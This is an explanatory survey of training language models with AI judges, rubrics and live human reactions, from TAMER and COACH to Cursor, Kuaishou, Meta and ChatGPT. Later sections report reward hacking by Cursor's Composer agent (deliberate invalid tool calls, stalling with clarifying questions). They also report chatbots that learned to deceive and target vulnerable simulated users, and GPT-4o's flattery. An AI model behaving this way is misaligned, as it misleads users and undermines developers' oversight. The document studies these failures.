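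Human raters preferred online DPO's Reddit summaries to offline DPO's 64% of the time and preferred offline DPO's 8% of the time. When they compared summaries from four methods at once, they chose online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, standard RLHF's 6%, and RLHF with AI labels' 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO wrote longer responses, which raters often favor, but it also scored higher among responses of similar length.

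But the policies differed in their source of feedback as well as in the freshness of their data. The offline policy learned from human comparisons, and the online one learned from the judgments of a much larger model. When Guo and colleagues used smaller judges, online DPO lost much of its advantage. The table gives its win rate on the summaries, as evaluated by another AI model, Gemini Pro.

| Judge used in training | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
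|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as the policy | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| One size larger | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| Largest | 95% | 82% | 87% |

When the AI judge was no larger than the policy, training on its fresh verdicts gave worse results than training offline on stored human comparisons. Human raters saw a smaller difference, with average quality scores of 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5.

One of Guo's experiments comes close to the central question of whether to consult a judge during training or train a substitute. It compared two runs of online DPO. In one, the large PaLM 2 model compared each new pair of responses as the policy produced it. In the other, a reward model trained on PaLM 2's earlier labels made the comparisons. The policy trained with the reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with live labels.

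When the original judge was inexpensive and fast enough to consult every time, replacing it with a fixed reward model made the policy considerably worse. The researchers suggest that the reward model failed to generalize as the policy's outputs changed. Periodic retraining might have closed some of the gap, but they didn't try it. The result is also weak evidence about replacing people, whose answers are noisier and who can't supply 256,000 of them on demand.

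### AI judges and rubrics as stored judgment

An AI judge learned what a good summary looks like from text that people wrote, and often from people's ratings of earlier models' responses, though usually not from comparisons collected for the task at hand. Like a reward model, it lets developers reuse human judgment on millions of outputs without asking anyone again, but the people who supplied that judgment may never have considered the developer's goals.

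A *rubric*, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply, adds judgment meant for the task. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work on harmlessness in which a text rubric was the only human supervision of the AI's labels. For a medical question, a rubric might give three points for naming a dangerous drug interaction, two for saying when to see a doctor and one for explaining technical terms. A doctor could write it in half an hour, and the judge could apply it to every response the policy gives to that question. Rubrics for 1,000 questions would take 500 hours, comparable to the 833 hours of comparisons in the earlier example, while a single general rubric might take an afternoon.

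A rubric puts people's judgment into words they can read and correct, rather than into a reward model's parameters. Guo's group changed their judge's instructions to favor helpful and short responses, and then helpful and *very* short ones. The policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to 90 under the first instructions and 40 under the second. Quality fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, but stayed above the starting model's 3.19. Changing a reward model like this would have required new labels and retraining.

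This flexibility means that small differences in wording can matter a great deal. When Rafailov's group asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, it preferred DPO to PPO 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54%, making DPO the preferred method and bringing the result closer to the 58% that people gave.

Rubrics also capture only what people can put into words. If users like one assistant's tone but can't say why, their comparisons contain information that no rubric does. Ordinary language can still describe many goals that no formula captures, and a capable judge can fill in the details.

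### What remains of the case for a trained reward model

An AI judge answers in seconds and needs no wages, so saving labor and avoiding delay aren't reasons to prefer a reward model over it. But a reward model still requires less computation. It scores eight responses in eight passes, while comparing all 28 pairs of those responses in both orders takes 56 calls to an AI judge, which may also write out its reasoning each time. Developers can reduce this computation by having the AI judge compare only one pair per prompt, as Guo's group did, or give each response a numerical score. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses scores, arguing that a choice between two responses carries too little information.

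AI judges also help less when the policy has already learned from an equally strong model. Sharma (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined pipelines that first train a model to imitate one AI's responses and then train it on another AI's judgments. Almost all the improvement in the second stage came from using a stronger model as the judge than as the source of the responses. Imitating GPT-4's responses alone worked better than the existing pipelines that used GPT-4 as the judge.

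A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to imitate. It can use a weaker judge only if judging responses is easier than writing them. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that it is. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, a larger PaLM 2 policy beat its starting model 77% of the time on helpfulness and offline DPO 59% of the time. *SAIL* (2026) describes methods that let the model being trained judge its own outputs through DPO's implied reward. Swamy's group also improved a policy by filtering its responses with its own implied reward, but a separate reward model ranked responses much more accurately than the implied reward did.

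Like a reward model, an AI judge can have persistent biases that the policy can learn to exploit. Developers therefore need some human comparisons to check the judge, even if they train no reward model. Checking it on 500 fresh pairs takes about eight hours at a minute each. If the judge consistently disagrees with people, developers can try to describe the difference in the rubric. If they can't describe it, they still have a reason to fit a reward model to people's choices.

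## Where live human reactions serve as the reward

In some settings, developers train a policy directly on people's reactions to its outputs. Early examples were robots and game-playing agents, each trained by one person who watched and pressed a button. More recent examples are commercial products whose users react to the output anyway, so developers don't have to pay raters.

### Training an agent by praise and criticism

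The obvious way to use a trainer's button presses is to treat each one as a reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 experiment in which a trainer gave a learning agent +0.5 or −0.5. The agent learned useful behavior when the feedback was consistent and worse behavior when it wasn't.

Treating praise as reward can also create loops. If a trainer praises a robot for every step toward a door and ignores its steps away from it, the robot can collect unlimited praise by walking back and forth. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which such loops led to unintended behavior.

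*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, avoids adding up praise over time. It fits a model $\hat H(s, a)$ that predicts what feedback the trainer would give to action $a$ in situation $s$. If $h_t$ is the feedback at time $t$, the fitted model is

$$\hat H = \arg\min_{H} \sum_t \big[H(s_t, a_t) - h_t\big]^2$$

In TAMER, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It therefore contains a reward model, even though the trainer is present throughout. One advantage is that after enough feedback the agent depends less on how often the trainer can respond, as Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

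*COACH* (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan's group developed, has no such model. After each action, it changes the policy's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $f_t$ is the trainer's signal and $\alpha$ sets the step size. This is the REINFORCE update for a single action, with the person's signal in place of the score minus a baseline. The group interprets that signal as an estimate of the *advantage*:

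$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the agent's expected future reward if it takes action $a$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^\pi(s)$ is its expected future reward if it behaves as usual from the start. On this view, the trainer judges the action against what the agent normally does, and so has already subtracted the baseline $V^\pi(s)$.

### Feedback depends on the learner's current skill

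MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge this way by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. The dog followed a script in which it behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback on its first step, given on a scale from −50 to 50.

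People whose dog had behaved badly gave that step an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved acceptably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well. People therefore praised or criticized the same step in the same place depending on what the dog had done before.

The advantage has the same property. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, that advantage drops to about −5. The best action's advantage falls from about 10 to 0 as the agent learns to take it, much as trainers stop praising a skill that the learner has mastered.

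TAMER is designed as if feedback on an action didn't depend on the current policy, so it can unlearn correct behavior. MacGlashan's group used it to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. They then trained the robot to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer gave it a single reward, but the robot then moved forward. The single reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying below its estimate for moving. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

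The dog experiment also suggests why old ratings can make a reward model less accurate. People may raise their standards as a policy improves, so a 7 out of 10 given last month may not mean the same as a 7 given today. Comparisons should be less affected, since the rater judges both outputs at the same time.

### Reaction time

People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The robot in the COACH experiments chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took another 6 to 24 actions before the feedback arrived. COACH therefore applies feedback to the action from six steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running sum of recent gradients that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at every step, so that feedback affects several recent actions instead of one.

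The trainer could choose how long a stretch of behavior to reward. Ordinary signals of +1 and −1 used $\lambda = 0.95$, which halves an action's share of the credit about every 0.45 seconds. A special signal of +4 used $\lambda = 0.9999$, which takes nearly four minutes to halve it, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence, such as turning toward a cylinder, driving to it and stopping.

COACH learned all five behaviors the researchers tried to teach, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and failed at the two that combined simpler skills. But the trainer had co-written the paper and knew which training strategies suited COACH.

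Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to a neural network that learned from images in the game Minecraft. Two of the researchers trained it to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room, using fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes for each task. The system stored each signal with the actions that preceded it and trained on the stored examples repeatedly, so it reused human judgments without a reward model. The feedback trained only very small layers, with at most 30 units each. The researchers also slowed the game down to give the trainers time to react.

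Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) algorithm can settle on a poor policy when the task values early rewards more than late ones, because it never applies that discount. They prove that a corrected version converges whether the trainer gives immediate rewards, marks actions as right or wrong, or reports advantages. The proof requires the trainer to follow one of these schemes consistently.

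These experiments show that a person can train a small agent live, but language models need far more feedback than one person can give. A popular product can provide that feedback if its users' ordinary behavior shows whether an output was useful.

### Accepting or rejecting a code suggestion

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit. Programmers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion, and otherwise keep typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

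The team wanted the model to make a suggestion only if the programmer had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive exactly when $p$ is above 0.25. For any threshold $c$, a reward of $1 - c$ for acceptance and $-c$ for rejection gives an expected reward of $p - c$. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

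A separately fitted model could also have decided when to show a suggestion. According to a 2022 analysis that Cursor's team cites, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small model with 11 inputs to score each situation and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The team guesses that this score predicted acceptance. They preferred to train the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions, so that the decision could draw on what the model had learned about code. They presume that the Tab model learns some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, but nobody fits that estimate separately.

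A policy gradient requires reactions to the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model receives 25 to 33 million requests. Even if only one request in a hundred led to a suggestion that someone accepted or rejected, each update would have at least 250,000 reactions, about 60 times as many as in the earlier language-model example. But the updates are slow enough that 1,000 of them would take two to three months.

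The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, and the improvement came almost entirely from fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new model would make 79, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

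That benefits programmers, but Jackson's team doesn't compare the new model with one that uses a fitted filter. The result therefore shows that live reward can work in a large product, but not that it works better than predicting the same clicks.

### A coding agent that exploited its reward

In 2026, Cursor extended this approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately but not the programmer. Training on real users avoids the errors that simulating them would introduce.

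Each cycle takes about five hours and collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. The team says the reward is noisy and that seeing progress takes large batches. They also try to train each version on reactions to that version, because older data would make it easier to over-optimize.

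In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, but both measures reflect the work's usefulness better than a thumbs-up does.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the agent's requests to read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these examples received no penalty, while ordinary failures received a negative reward and became less likely. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose on tasks it would probably fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

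The second concerned edits. Part of the reward depended on the code that Composer changed, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits, and the team says editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. The team noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

In both cases, the flaw was in the rules that turned users' behavior into a numerical reward. Someone has to decide how much a click or a follow-up message counts, when to record it and which examples to discard. Removing the reward model therefore brings back some of the difficulties of a hand-written reward.

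Jackson and Trapani's team argues that reward hacking is easier to catch in a live product, because users notice when the agent doesn't do its job, and each exploit becomes a bug report. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which leaves the user with nothing. It's less convincing for the clarifying questions, since each one can look reasonable on its own, and the problem showed up only in the overall editing rate.

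### User reactions against a reward model in a video app

The Chinese video app Kuaishou directly tested live reactions against a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that chooses short videos for the app's users. The previous version trained on a reward model's scores, but generating and scoring fresh recommendations took so much computing power that it could do this for only 1% of users. Reactions to videos that people have already seen need no extra scoring.

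The new reward is based on watch time. Raw watch time would favor long videos, so the system compares the time a user spent on a video with the time they spent on earlier videos of similar length. Videos that rank in the top quarter of their batch by this measure get +1, videos the user marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

The table shows how three versions changed users' behavior compared with the previous system.

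| Measure | Reward model | User reactions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app, main app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes, main app | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments, main app | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Videos forwarded, main app | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |
| Time in app, Lite app | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
| Likes, Lite app | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
| Comments, Lite app | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

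The version trained on live user reactions did slightly better on time in the app, which the company considers its most important measure. The version trained on the reward model did much better on likes, comments and forwarding. But the live reward was mostly watch time, while the reward model combined several objectives. Each version improved what its reward measured, so we can't tell from the table whether live reactions are better than a model's predictions of them. A fair test would train one policy on actual watch time and another on predicted watch time. All three versions also had a new network design, which accounts for some of the gains over the old system.

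A second experiment in the report is easier to interpret. It changed which system had chosen the videos, but kept the watch-time reward and about the same number of training examples. When all the videos came from Kuaishou's older recommendation system, comments on the main app fell by 5.0% and likes by 0.2%. When the researchers included videos that OneRec itself had chosen, comments rose by 6.4% and likes by 2.9%. Live reactions thus seem more useful when people react to the policy's own outputs, as with the comparisons in earlier sections.

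### Conversations contain few ratings

Every video has a watch time, but most chatbot responses get no rating. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the messages people sent in a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Another 26.5% repeated a request with a correction, clarification or other feedback, such as asking for more detail.

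This second group contains a lot of information, but not as a number. The researchers had a language model rewrite the unsatisfactory response using the person's feedback, then trained the policy with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. For requests that drew no feedback, they summarized the user's earlier conversations in a short profile. A public reward model used the profile to rank 64 possible responses, and the researchers trained the policy on the best and worst.

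The reward model could also override the user's feedback, because the researchers discarded any rewrite that it scored below the original. The feedback wasn't strictly live either. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its replies with new ones written by a Llama model, so the users had never seen the responses that their messages appeared to criticize.

Meta tried to use ratings in a product where people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe classifiers that predict how a user will react to a response, including whether they will give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for these two reactions agreed well with a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. But the team concluded that the classifiers were unsuitable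 as a direct reward, for four reasons:

- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and wait for the final answer. The classifier therefore favored long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and similar pleasantries are common. The classifier learned to favor flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive ratings from others. The classifier could predict ratings by recognizing the kind of conversation without judging the response.
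- The classifier gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Using the raw ratings as the reward would not solve the first two problems, because the bias comes from when people choose to click. REINFORCE would make farewells more likely for the same reason the classifier scored them highly. The third and fourth problems are easier to correct, since a baseline that compares responses within the same conversation removes anything they share.

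After a failed experiment with one version of the chatbot, Nie and colleagues used the classifiers only as an extra score when selecting good responses to imitate. Their main reward came from the model of annotators' preferences, which they kept retraining. One such model predicted 72.5% of the preferences in its latest batch of data but only 57.2% in the following month's batch. Live ratings would not go out of date like this, but they were too biased to replace the model.

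### One piece of feedback per task

An AI assistant that works for one person gets very little feedback. The user might comment on a finished report, but won't read eight versions of it. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, using a simulated user who gives one score and one comment per task.

Training directly on that single attempt is possible, but if the attempt was poor, the feedback doesn't show the agent a better one. The researchers' method gets more out of each comment:

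1. The system saves a copy of the files before the agent starts work.
2. The agent completes the task once, and the user gives feedback.
3. The agent attempts the task seven more times in separate copies of the saved files.
4. A frozen copy of the original model reads the first attempt and the user's feedback, and writes a rubric.
5. The frozen model scores the seven new attempts against the rubric, and the policy trains on those scores.

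The update never uses the user's own score. The frozen model tended to give higher scores than the user did, so mixing the two kinds of score would have made the user's attempt look worse than it was.

Over a series of research tasks, this method raised the agent's average score by 10.7 points out of 100, compared with 5.6 for training on the single attempt. On office tasks, this method raised the score by 4.5 points, while training on the single attempt lowered it by 0.4. Extra attempts help only if the gain from finding better ones outweighs the scoring mistakes. Tan's group proves that the method chooses a better attempt on average if this gain is more than twice the largest scoring error, not counting any error common to all the attempts. If scores can be wrong by up to 0.05, seven attempts must offer an expected improvement of more than 0.10 over one for this guarantee to apply.

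The rubric works as a temporary reward model for a single task, but it's unclear how much the user's feedback contributes to it. In a short test, the method still improved the agent when 80% of the feedback was misleading, and did better than a rubric based on the task description alone. Much of the useful information may therefore have come from the first attempt.

### Politeness and hidden failures

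When people respond in words, a model has to interpret their responses. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how much a few misreadings can matter. In the study, a small language model worked in a simulated online shop each day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model judged successful based on the customer's reaction.

Some simulated customers were polite even when the agent failed. In one case the agent bought nothing, the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the exchange the top score. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because they had trained on one to three scoring mistakes like this. Their scores fell from about 13 points out of 100 to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

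Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction contains a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, this check cut the share of polite complaints and farewells mistaken for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs did well for two weeks but then declined, even though few of their training examples were failures. The stricter judge accepted only about two examples a day, though Kongsilp doesn't establish that this caused the decline.

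Interpreting customers' reactions more accurately can't help when customers don't know the outcome. In a second simulation, the agent changed bookings and orders in a database that customers couldn't see. Customers sincerely thanked the agent, and the judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. After this training, the share of airline tasks that the larger of two models completed fell from 25% to 2%.

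These customers were simulated and the models were tiny, so the exact rates may not apply to real products. But the problem with unseen outcomes doesn't depend on model size. In Wen's programming experiment, real people showed the same weakness when they approved programs with errors they had missed.

### Manipulation and flattery

Even users who can see the result may reward something that is bad for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The chatbots reliably learned to deceive and manipulate. For example, a booking assistant could earn approval by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

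Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots also learned to target those users and behave well with everyone else. Someone who checked only the average approval rate or a few random conversations could easily miss this. Using another model to filter out harmful responses helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

The simulation shows that a policy can learn manipulation from users' approval alone, without a reward model's mistakes to exploit. It doesn't show how often real users would reward such behavior, and the researchers chose settings where manipulation could earn approval.

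A milder version of this problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model at the time. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered such ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Ratings can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

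User ratings were therefore probably one of several causes, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated their effect. It also didn't say whether it trained on the ratings directly or through a reward model fitted to them. Either way, the case is evidence against rewarding responses because users rate them highly.

User reactions also failed as a safeguard. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. A trial that measures users' approval misses the same problems as a reward based on that approval, just as a reward model's scores can't show where the model is wrong.

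### When live reward works

Live reactions are a practical reward when people give them in the course of using the product. A programmer has to accept or ignore each code suggestion anyway, so this feedback takes no extra effort. Giving a thumbs-up does take extra effort, and the people who do it may differ from other users.

Each reaction is noisy, so this approach needs many of them. Distinguishing a 31% acceptance rate from a 30% one, with a standard error of half a percentage point, takes about 17,000 reactions to each version. If one Tab request in a hundred produced a reaction, Cursor's users would supply the 34,000 needed for two versions in about 12 minutes. If a chatbot's users rated one response in 80, each version would have to produce nearly 1.4 million responses. A company with a few thousand users may never collect enough reactions, and would get more from its feedback by fitting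 a model to it or using it to write rubrics.

The delay before users react has to be short compared with the time between updates. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which fits a five-hour update cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished result.

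Most importantly, the reaction has to closely reflect what users want. Actions are often better evidence of this than words. Kongsilp suggests learning from purchases, returns and cancellations, because a customer can be polite and still not buy anything. Some of these signals also reveal failures that the customer couldn't see at first, though only after a delay. For code, whether an edit is still there later is a better sign than whether the programmer initially accepted it.

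Even a good measure of what users want omits the effects on other people. When Kuaishou sent all the traffic in a test group to its new model, likes, comments and other interactions rose by 9.6% to 29.2%, but views of new videos without an established audience fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on the Lite app. The viewers' reactions did not capture this loss to the people who had made the videos.
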